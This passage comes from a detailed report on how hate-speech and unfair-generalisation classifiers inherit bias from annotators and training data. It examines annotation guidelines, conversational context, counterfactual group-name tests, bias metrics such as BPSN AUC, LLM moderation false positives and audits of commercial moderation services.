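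The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of its members agreed on 74 per cent of the tweets on average, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The second group received detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Its pairs agreed on 94 per cent, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech. Its pairs agreed on 73 per cent, with a kappa of 0.15, so the short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions.

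The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the guidelines very likely caused the improvement. The rarer answer, presumably "hateful", made up about 17 per cent of answers with the guidelines and about 20 per cent in the other groups, as calculated from agreement and kappa. The annotators with guidelines therefore did not agree more just because they marked almost nothing.

This result seems to conflict with the UCC team's trials, in which fuller definitions did not improve agreement. The two are compatible if those definitions were more like Röttger's short one than his guidelines. If a generalisation is defined as a claim about a group of people as such, annotators must still decide whether "the Greeks" means a people or their governments, and whether a hedged statistic counts. Detailed guidelines could settle both questions. Price and colleagues do not report the text of the definitions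 they rejected or the agreement each version produced, so this explanation is a guess. Their trials were also small, and they judged the quality of the answers by hand, looking for obviously wrong labels.

Guidelines do not always produce high agreement, either. The 18 research assistants who labelled the Gab posts had a manual and were trained thoroughly in person, but Davani and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.23. A version of kappa that adjusts for the rarity of hate speech gave 0.67. It may be harder to apply a manual consistently to thousands of posts than to 200.

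Agreement also does not show that a rule is good. If guidelines said that remarks about cyclists never count as unfair generalisations, annotators would all leave the comment "Cyclists think the rules don't apply to them" unmarked, and cyclists could still object. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 paper on annotation methods, proposes recording which guidelines annotators relied on for each label. These records would at least show whether annotators left a comment unmarked because of such a rule or because they saw no generalisation.

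The UCC mixes the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Price and colleagues had a descriptive aim. They wanted annotators to share an understanding of the questions, so that any remaining disagreement would reflect reasonable readings of the comment. But they also used a prescriptive method, removing annotators who gave too many wrong answers to test comments, though they tested only cases they considered clear. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets between the two approaches neither record a meaningful range of opinions nor apply one rule consistently.

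### Showing the previous comment

The comment "Keep the hell out" sounds rude on its own, but not if it replies to someone asking for the title of a film. Price and colleagues told the UCC's annotators that most comments were replies to others they would not see, but that they should be able to answer the questions without seeing them. Experiments on toxicity give some idea of how often annotators can judge a comment without that context.

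In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions to two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw each comment alone, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The two groups' labels differed for only 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. Nine of these were labelled toxic only when shown with context, and four only when shown without it.

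Most comments were harmless with or without context. Workers who saw the context labelled 16 comments as toxic, and those who did not see it missed nine of these. When a label is rare, a small change across the whole dataset can therefore replace most of the positive examples.

Some of the changes may be due to chance, because three people judged each comment in each group and different people can label the same text differently. In the previous section's invented example, where 18 per cent of comments were open to two readings, two panels of three would differ on 4.7 per cent of comments even if both saw the same thing. The Wikipedia workers seem to have agreed more than the annotators in that example, so chance probably explains only part of the 5.2 per cent. The study could not measure how much, because it had no second group without context.

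A larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), found that context more often made comments seem less toxic than more toxic. New annotators were shown the previous comment when labelling 10,000 news comments that others had already labelled without context. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7 per cent of the comments. The share of annotators who considered a comment toxic fell for 24 per cent of comments and rose for only 10 per cent. Xenos and colleagues describe this as consistent with the Wikipedia study, although context had made comments seem more toxic there.

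Differences in method could explain the contradiction. Xenos and colleagues compared two sets of annotators recruited at different times, and the newer ones may just have been more lenient. In the Wikipedia study, workers who saw the previous comment also had to say whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. Pavlopoulos and colleagues added this question because workers tended to ignore long contexts, but it may have made them look harder for toxicity.

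Having the same people judge each comment twice avoids differences between groups of annotators. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), annotators judged tweets alone and, three months later, with up to five preceding tweets. The researchers then examined cases to see why judgements change. Context had helped in 55 per cent of these cases, it had no particular importance in 31 per cent, and the label was arbitrary in the other 14 per cent.

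Context may matter more for generalisations than for toxicity. A reader can often recognise an insult without knowing its target, but may need to know who "they" are to tell whether a remark about them is a generalisation.

### Guessing what someone else would feel

To answer the UCC's second question, annotators have to predict how a member of the target group would react. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues tested how well people do this across political lines in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). They use "vicarious offence" to mean the offence that one person expects another to take.

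One study used 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and aimed for 20 annotators per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Annotators said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought supporters of the other parties would find it. The researchers could then check these predictions against the reactions those supporters had given.

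Democrats and Independents predicted each other's reactions reasonably well but predicted Republicans' reactions poorly, and Republicans were the worst predictors. For example, Republicans expected Independents to take offence at a comment calling for Donald Trump's imprisonment over the insurrection, but Independents did not.

Agreement between groups did not indicate accuracy. Democrats and Independents agreed more about what would offend Republicans than any other pair did about the third group, yet both were often wrong. Similarly, for comments about abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed with each other about what would offend Democrats more than they agreed with Democrats.

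This is a serious problem for the UCC's unfair label. One UCC comment reads "Progressives ALWAYS go over the top". If no progressives judged it, the annotators could all have answered yes because they shared a mistaken idea of how easily progressives take offence. Neither alpha nor a larger panel of outsiders would reveal a shared mistake like this. Including a few progressives might, but the UCC's annotators were not asked whether they belonged to the group in the comment.

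The comparison has limits. American party supporters may misjudge one another more than drivers misjudge cyclists, and taking offence is not the same as feeling that a claim is unfair. Weerasooriya and colleagues chose many comments on which automatic classifiers had disagreed and added others about guns and abortion, so the errors would probably be less frequent in an ordinary comment section.

The phrase "a member of that group" is another difficulty, because annotators could take it to mean any member at all. In the dialect experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers were much more likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone than that it offended them. They also agreed more on whether it could offend anyone (kappa 0.48) than on whether it offended them (0.30). Asking about other people therefore need not lower agreement, but a tweet has to offend only one person to count as offensive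 to "anyone". If the UCC's annotators read "a member" in the same way, they would have called almost every generalisation unfair, because a sweeping remark about a large group will annoy somebody. This could help explain why nearly all the comments labelled as generalisations are also labelled unfair.

Even with a correct prediction of which comments a group finds offensive, a moderator would not know which ones to remove. Members of each political group wanted only 17 to 23 per cent of the general comments they found offensive to be kept off social media.

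### The UCC's unknown annotators

These studies do not establish what the UCC's annotators believed or which groups they belonged to. Price and colleagues note that the platform could provide only the country or city of some annotators. The studies of beliefs and backgrounds also come almost entirely from the United States, while the UCC's annotators came from ten countries. For instance, the link between racist beliefs and lower ratings in an American survey does not establish that the UCC's labels are too lenient on remarks about Black people.

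The experiments on instructions and context are easier to apply to the UCC, because they compare tasks and the UCC's questionnaire is public. Based on their results, different guidelines would probably have changed some of the labels, but the experiments don't show which ones.

The corpus contains an average of about 416 individual answers per annotator, which is enough to see who marks generalisations often and who rarely does. For frequently mentioned groups, researchers could also check whether an annotator is stricter about remarks on bankers than about similar remarks on immigrants. Such a pattern would show a bias but not explain it, and researchers would still have to ask bankers and immigrants whether they felt the remarks were unfair.

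## Controlled tests of classifiers: changing the group named in a sentence

A classifier can copy its annotators' mistakes or learn patterns that no annotator intended. Researchers use counterfactual tests to check whether it reacts to the name of a group, changing only that name in a sentence and comparing the scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tested their toxicity classifier, which was trained on Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. With "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian" in the same position, the scores were 0.46, 0.28 and 0.04. Since only the group name changed, the differences must come from how the classifier treats those words.

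### How a name becomes evidence of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced errors like these to the training data. They had trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and early versions gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" high toxicity scores. In the data, "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. "Homosexual" was four times as common in toxic comments as overall, and "Muslim" twice as common. "Atheist" and "feminist" were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

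The word was a stronger clue to toxicity than these ratios suggest. In a test set from the same source, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If that also holds for the training data, about 640 training comments contained "gay" and about 370 of them, or 58 per cent, were toxic, so labelling every comment with the word as toxic would be right more often than not. The classifier could take context into account, but it had too few harmless examples to learn when the word did not indicate toxicity. Short comments were at particular risk of being wrongly labelled toxic, because toxic comments tend to be short.

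To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia article passages that contained the over-represented terms, nearly all of them harmless. They added enough passages for each term that the toxic share of comments containing it matched the share for the whole dataset at every comment length. For comparison, they trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 random passages added instead. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 77,000 template-based sentences, of which half were toxic. One harmless template was "I am a [group] person, ask me anything", and one toxic template was "I hate all [group]".

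Only the targeted passages helped. For each of 51 identity terms, the researchers measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose to 77.72 with the random ones. These totals presumably cover all ten training runs, because 51 gaps from a single run could not add up to more than 51. If so, the targeted passages shrank the average gap from about 15 percentage points to about 10. They barely changed AUC on ordinary comments, which went from 0.960 to 0.959.

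This is good evidence that a shortage of harmless mentions caused part of the bias. But about 70 per cent of the gap remained, so either the added passages were too unlike real comments to correct the problem fully, or something else also contributed to the bias.

Whether the bias harms anyone depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues point out that removing high-scoring comments would make it harder to discuss topics where people naturally use the word "gay". If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing the word would appear sooner than others.

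Newer classifiers can also depend heavily on single words. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 20,000 news comments and estimated how much each word contributed to its scores. The classifier's AUC was 0.94, but in some false positives, one swearword or political term accounted for most of the score. They examined only a few comments this way, so their study does not show how often this happens.

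### Measuring the bias in real comments

Template sentences are much simpler than what people write under news stories. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, therefore devised five measures that also work on real comments. One measures whether toxic comments that mention a group score higher or lower than other toxic comments, and a second does the same for harmless comments. The other three are versions of AUC, the probability that a toxic ("positive") comment scores higher than a harmless ("negative") one, and differ in which comments they compare. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not. BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic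 comments that mention the group with harmless comments that do not.

The three AUC measures work for unfair generalisations too. Suppose that a classifier scores these eight invented comments, two of which mention immigrants.

| Comment | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants never bother to learn the rules." | Unfair generalisation | 0.90 |
| "Drivers think they own the street." | Unfair generalisation | 0.80 |
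| "My immigrant neighbours run the bakery." | Acceptable | 0.70 |
| "Landlords care about nothing but rent." | Unfair generalisation | 0.60 |
| "The library should open on Sundays." | Acceptable | 0.20 |
| "I agree with the mayor about the budget." | Acceptable | 0.15 |
| "Has anyone tried the new bus route?" | Acceptable | 0.10 |
| "Lovely photograph." | Acceptable | 0.05 |

The classifier's only mistake is ranking the comment about the bakery above the one about landlords. The next table shows how this mistake affects each measure.

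| Measure | Scores of unfair comments | Scores of acceptable comments | Pairs in the right order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 14 of 15 | 0.93 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.90 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The overall AUC of 0.93 makes the classifier look good because most of the 15 pairs do not involve the comment about the bakery. Subgroup AUC does not reveal the problem either, since the classifier ranks the two comments about immigrants correctly. Only BPSN AUC reveals the bias, with a value of 0.50, which means the classifier does no better than chance at ranking harmless mentions of immigrants below unfair remarks about other people. A site that set its threshold low enough to catch the comment about landlords would also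 flag the one about the bakery.

Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. For template sentences containing "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 and BNSP AUC was 1.0, but BPSN AUC was 0.43. This means that harmless sentences with the word scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more than half the time. The developers later added harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues had done, and a later version reached a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

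The researchers then assembled Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million comments from news sites, and asked people to label the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. On these real comments, both versions of the model showed more bias than on the templates, and the results varied more between groups. The dataset also had the same training problem, since 8 per cent of all comments were toxic, compared with 28 per cent of those that mentioned gay people.

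A recent classifier trained on Civil Comments without any correction has the same weakness. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 of the comments. Its overall AUC was 0.94, but its BPSN AUC was 0.76 for comments mentioning black people, 0.78 for white people, 0.80 for gay people, 0.82 for Muslims and 0.91 for Christians. The low figure for white people suggests that the problem extends beyond minorities, perhaps because comments that mention white people are often arguments about race. Some of these figures come from small samples. For example, only 146 test comments mention black people.

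A low BPSN AUC does not prove that a group's name itself raised the scores, because real comments about the group may also differ from other comments in subject and tone. A counterfactual test can prove that it did, but only for the sentences tested. BPSN AUC also assumes that the labels are right, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot detect a bias that the classifier has learned from its annotators.

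### Negation, counter-speech and reclaimed words

People also name groups to defend them. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 3,728 short test cases to test whether classifiers recognise this. The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it. Five annotators checked each case, and agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93) because the researchers had written cases with clear answers and dropped the few that caused disagreement.

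The researchers tested two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services. The table shows how often three of these systems wrongly flagged harmless cases as hateful.

| Harmless use of language | BERT, first set of tweets | BERT, second set of tweets | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention, such as "I live with two [group]" | 79% | 41% | 16% |
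| Praise, such as "[Group] are great" | 78% | 47% | 46% |
| Negated hate, such as "We shouldn't let [group] suffer" | 87% | 88% | 96% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 73% | 67% | 84% |
| Condemning hate without quoting it | 71% | 70% | 82% |
| Slurs that members of a group have reclaimed | 60% | 67% | 72% |

Perspective handled neutral mentions much better than the BERT classifiers did, but was worse on negation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The fourth system, SiftNinja, flagged few harmless cases except those with slurs, but only because it flagged very little overall, including just 9 per cent of the hateful cases.

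HateCheck also includes counterfactual tests, in which 421 of its sentences appear in seven versions, each naming a different group. Perspective's accuracy on these was between 79 and 81 per cent for every group, so it would have seemed fair to someone who only compared groups, even though it misclassified nearly all the negated sentences. The first BERT classifier correctly classified 35 per cent of the sentences that mentioned women, but at least 69 per cent of those that mentioned any other group.

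These results from 2020 describe older systems, and the test cases are simpler than most real comments. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a system lacks a particular weakness.

HateCheck would also need new labels before anyone could use it to test a classifier for unfair generalisations. It labels "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful because artists are not a protected group, but most UCC annotators would presumably call that sentence an unfair generalisation. The sentences of praise in the table are also generalisations, though few members of the groups would object to them.

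### When equal scores are the wrong goal

Counterfactual tests usually assume that a sentence deserves the same score whichever group it names. Garg and colleagues formalise this by requiring the difference between the two scores to stay below a chosen limit:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

The test compares a classifier's outputs f(x) and f(x′), where x is the original sentence and x′ is the version with another group's name. The outputs should differ by no more than ε, the largest difference the tester will accept. The original Wikipedia-trained classifier had an average difference of 0.14 on short, harmless comments from another forum.

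Changing the group named in a sentence can also change what the sentence means. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people often use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they do not. A classifier that scored both the same would either miss the insult or flag the harmless remark. Other swaps produce sentences that nobody would write. For example, replacing "Christians" with "Jews" in "Christians go to church" makes the sentence odd and probably false.

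A classifier can also give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. In one version of the classifier, Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, so the group named in a comment could not affect its score. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61. That version passes the counterfactual test perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags both harmless sentences.

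Another version, trained to give similar scores to sentences that differed only in the group named, missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these were toxic partly because of the group they named, so naming a different group would have changed the correct label. The new version also corrected 20 of the original classifier's mistakes, but none of these involved a comment whose toxicity depended on the group named.

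Later researchers tried to exclude unsuitable swaps automatically. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) uses a language model to estimate how likely each sentence is and discards swaps that make the sentence much less likely. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that a classifier trained to equalise its scores within only the remaining pairs treated groups more evenly without losing accuracy. This method should exclude the Jews-and-church example. It might also discard a sensible sentence, such as "My immigrant neighbour is a judge", because people seldom say such things about that group.

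Swaps are even riskier for the unfair generalisation label, which depends on how a member of the named group would feel. A banker might think "Bankers have plenty of money" is fair, but a pensioner with a small income could resent the same claim about pensioners. A tester would have to ask people about each version separately, or use sentences that do not generalise about anyone. For example, "I had lunch with two bankers" and "I had lunch with two pensioners" should both score close to zero.

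### Large language models

Many sites and researchers now ask a large language model whether a comment is acceptable instead of training a classifier. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, examined how often such models flag harmless comments, and why. They took comments that annotators had not labelled as toxic, offensive or hateful from the datasets Civil Comments, Social Bias Frames and IsHate (a collection of hate speech from several platforms). They separated comments that contained offensive words from those that did not. In separate prompts, they asked GPT-4o to say whether each comment was toxic, yes or no, and to rate it from 1 to 5. The table shows the false positive rates, calculated from the study's counts.

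| Dataset | Offensive words | Comments | Flagged by the yes-or-no question | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | No | 28,619 | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Civil Comments | Yes | 1,381 | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| Social Bias Frames | No | 23,457 | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Social Bias Frames | Yes | 6,462 | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| IsHate | No | 13,605 | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| IsHate | Yes | 4,264 | 73.2% | 56.7% |

Offensive words clearly made a false alarm more likely. Some apparent false alarms on IsHate may be correct, though, because its annotators looked for hate speech, and an insult that attacks no group can be toxic without being hateful.

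Wang and colleagues say that comments without offensive words accounted for roughly half of all false positives under both prompts. Their counts support this for the yes-or-no prompt, where the share was 42 per cent, but not for the rating prompt, where it was 24 per cent. Asking for a rating and acting only on high ones also sharply reduced false positives, so the wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of threshold does for an older classifier.

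To look for associations with topics and groups, Wang and colleagues gave three models short, harmless comments that each had wrongly flagged and asked who had probably written them and in what situation. GPT-4 Turbo attributed "Silence would suit you better" to someone in a heated online debate. The researchers measured how much closer these imagined scenes were to various topics than the comments themselves were, and did the same for comments the models had correctly passed. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the scenes for wrongly flagged comments. The differences for racial groups and for men and women were mostly small.

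The researchers acknowledge that these scenes do not explain the models' decisions, so they also ran a controlled test. They put different introductions before 5,000 harmless comments. After "In a discussion about something, someone commented", GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98 per cent of them. It flagged 1.36 per cent when the introduction described a Democrat speaking about politics, and 2.14 per cent when the speaker was a Republican. For GPT-4, the three rates were 0.60, 0.60 and 0.76 per cent, a difference of only eight comments between the two parties. The introductions changed the supposed author, so the test does not show how the models treat comments *about* Democrats or Republicans.

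False positive rates also depend heavily on the task. Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models in that experiment, flagged 5.6 per cent of the comments with the neutral introduction. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a model of the same name on seven sets of moderation examples, and it flagged 85 per cent of the harmless ones. The examples included prompts designed to provoke false alarms, so they were harder than ordinary comments. Another small model, OLMo-2-7B, flagged 10 per cent of the harmless examples but missed 54 per cent of the harmful ones. Hu did not swap group names, but reports that Llama and another model, Mistral-7B, flagged a harmless statement in which people described themselves.

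In the most recent counterfactual test, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song ran four current language models on HateCheck, including its 421 sentences that appear with seven groups. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful and harmless cases was at least 95 per cent. Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared when the researchers compared sentences that were identical except for the group named. Most of the apparent differences had come from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

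Misses were less evenly distributed across groups. Wang and Song compared each model's miss rate for one group with its average miss rate for the other six, using the same sentences. The miss rate for women was higher by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two hateful sentences about women. Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants slightly more often, sometimes treating them as political opinion.

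The models had to give a reason for each answer. In 22 of the 30 cases that Wang and Song compared for Hy4, the model described a hateful sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one person, but called the same sentence about another group an attack on that group. One sentence contained the phrase "women like you", which a reader could reasonably read as being about one person. But the models treated the same phrase as an attack on a group when it named trans people. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap. It also led one model to miss more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition did not mention by name.

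This is encouraging evidence that current models no longer treat the mere name of a group as abuse, at least in simple sentences. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 96 of the 421 sentences were harmless and the models may have seen HateCheck in training, as it has been public for years. The older problem also seems to persist in some dedicated detectors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a replication, found that most of the detectors tested flagged many harmless texts about gay people, although the data from the study it replicated did not show this pattern.

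### The missing test of the UCC label

None of these studies tested a classifier trained on the UCC's unfair generalisation label. Price et al., Gilda et al. and Mozes et al. all reported how well their classifiers ranked comments overall, which cannot reveal this kind of bias.

There is reason to expect a classifier of unfair generalisations to rely on group names, because an unfair generalisation almost always mentions a group, while a toxic comment need not. If 90 per cent of unfair generalisations and 15 per cent of other comments named a group, a program that only looked for group names would have an AUC of (0.90 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.88. It would also flag every harmless mention of a group. BERT's AUC on the UCC was only 0.74, so either group names separate real comments less well than in this example or BERT did not learn the shortcut. The shortcut may partly explain the 0.90 that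 Mozes and colleagues reached with a larger model.

Researchers could test for this bias without collecting many new labels. They could name cyclists, bankers, immigrants and party supporters in sentences that do not generalise, and see which groups raise the classifier's score. They could also calculate BPSN AUC from the existing corpus, because it requires only acceptable comments about the group and unfair generalisations about other groups. BNSP AUC would be much less precise, since the UCC contains few unfair generalisations about any one group.

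## Audits of moderation services in use

Many websites do not train their own classifier. They send each comment to a technology company's service and receive a score, without access to the model or its training data. Researchers can audit the service without that access too, by sending it comments whose labels they already know. This shows which comments the service would flag, but not what any website did with the scores.

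### Five services on four datasets

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, which belongs to Jigsaw and is separate from Google Cloud's service. The texts came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen focus on implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen consists partly of sentences written by a language model.

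The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful or toxic texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
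| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

Every service missed a larger share of the implied hate than of the explicit abuse. Perspective was the most lenient service on ToxiGen, flagging 1.2 per cent of the harmless sentences and missing 75.4 per cent of the hateful ones. Google's service missed almost no toxic comments in Civil Comments but flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

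One figure in the table is probably wrong. Half of the ToxiGen sentences were hateful, so a service that missed 33.2 per cent of them and flagged 5.6 per cent of the rest would have an accuracy of about 81 per cent. Hartmann and colleagues give OpenAI's accuracy as 70.3 per cent, which would imply a miss rate of about 54 per cent.

Some of the misses depend on the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one, but most of the hateful sentences still scored below the auditors' threshold, which was apparently 0.5. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, Perspective would miss even more of them.

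The even split between harmless and toxic texts also makes the services look more precise than they would be on a newspaper's website. If 200 of 10,000 comments were toxic and Perspective made errors at the same rates as on Civil Comments, it would catch 158 toxic comments and flag 323 harmless ones, so two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. Google's service would flag more than 5,700 harmless comments.

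Even these estimates may be optimistic. For the overall figures on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts on which all the annotators had agreed, which leaves out the disputed comments that make unfair generalisations hard to label. Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective had an advantage on that dataset.

The audit's method may partly explain Google's poor results. The services divide abuse into different categories, and the auditors took each service's highest score among the categories that best matched a dataset. A service with several broad categories has more chances to flag a text. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Google may also have chosen a cautious setting, assuming that a person would check the results.

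The auditors compared errors for speech about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so the service must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

Other services made smaller errors in the same direction, especially on harmless speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. They often missed hate against disabled people. The services were most accurate on speech about women.

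Hartmann and colleagues warn that false alarms silence people and can drive them off a platform. They documented false alarms in their audit but did not follow users, so they did not test the effect on participation.

### Changing the name

The auditors also ran counterfactual tests to check whether the group names themselves affected the scores. They used 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one, and compared scores for about 25,700 pairs of template sentences and 9,200 pairs based on real posts from HateXplain.

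Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores given by all five services. "Gay" had the largest effect, raising scores by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless comment from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, though only in harmless sentences. OpenAI's reacted least overall.

The results do not support every claim in the audit's summary. The summary gives "black" as an example of a word the services rely on, but the average differences for Black people were small. Terms for Latinx people mostly lowered the scores. Terms for Muslims did not strongly affect the scores from Google's service, despite its many false alarms on texts about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused these false alarms, but did not establish this.

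### Why a plain mention can outscore an attack

The audit's third method uses SHAP, a technique for explaining a model's output, which hides words in different combinations to estimate how much each one raises or lowers the score. In harmless sentences that the services had flagged, group names such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" were among the words that raised the score most. In hateful sentences that the services had missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered it.

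A simplified example shows how scoring individual words can lead a service to flag harmless comments and miss unfair generalisations. Suppose a service starts every comment at 0.05, adds 0.50 for the word "Muslim", subtracts 0.05 for the word "lucky" and uses a threshold of 0.5. It flags "My Muslim neighbour mended our fence", which scores 0.55, but gives "They're lucky, that lot, never had to do a day's work" a score of zero. The second comment is an unfair generalisation, but it names no group, contains no insult and includes a cheerful word. The service receives only that sentence, so it can't identify "that lot" from the rest of the discussion as a human reader would.

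Real classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but they can learn the same shortcut from their training data, as happened with the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied. The auditors found that 85 per cent of the HateXplain sentences containing neutral group names had a hate label. Implied hate has no comparable clue, because each writer can hint at a group differently. For example, one ToxiGen sentence ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming any race.

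Two of the auditors also read samples of the mistakes, 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses, and sorted them by probable cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's false alarms and only 6 per cent of Perspective's. Google's largest category of false alarms was descriptive statements, at 35 per cent. Implied hate was the most common cause of misses for every service, at 19 to 28 per cent. In another 8 to 15 per cent of misses, the service failed to recognise an unusual expression for the group.

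These causes are less certain than the error rates. The readers disagreed with the dataset's label or could not classify the case 11 to 30 per cent of the time, depending on the service and the type of error. They also examined only mistakes, so their findings do not show how often the same words helped a service reach the right answer. The swaps are better evidence that names raise scores.

All these tests took place between March and August 2024. Hartmann and colleagues ran the error-rate comparison and the swaps twice, some months apart, and got consistent results, but the services may have changed in the more than two years since. The version of OpenAI's service they list dates from March 2023, and OpenAI now directs users to a different model.

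### Drag performers and news programmes

Benchmark datasets may contain little of the language that a particular community uses. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens, who often trade mock insults. Linguists have described this habit as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. A considerable number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. The researchers read the tweets and found that Perspective had misjudged words that are usually offensive but meant something else between these speakers.

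The comparison with white nationalists is slightly misleading because Perspective scores rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue politely that some people do not belong in the country. A low score for that tweet would fit the tool's definition, although a moderator who relied on the tool to find hate would miss the tweet. The high scores for affectionate insults are clearer errors, because friends who enjoy the joke are unlikely to leave the conversation. The study does not show that Twitter removed any of these tweets, and prominent performers may write differently from other LGBTQ users.

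*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a newer audit, found similar problems when it compared Perspective's "identity attack" scores with annotators' judgements of posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Perspective tended to give high scores to posts that repeated a slur, including one that quoted someone else's hate, one that used the word as British slang for a cigarette, and one that paraphrased a song. The researchers chose these examples because Perspective and the annotators disagreed especially widely on them, so the examples show what kinds of errors occur but not how often.

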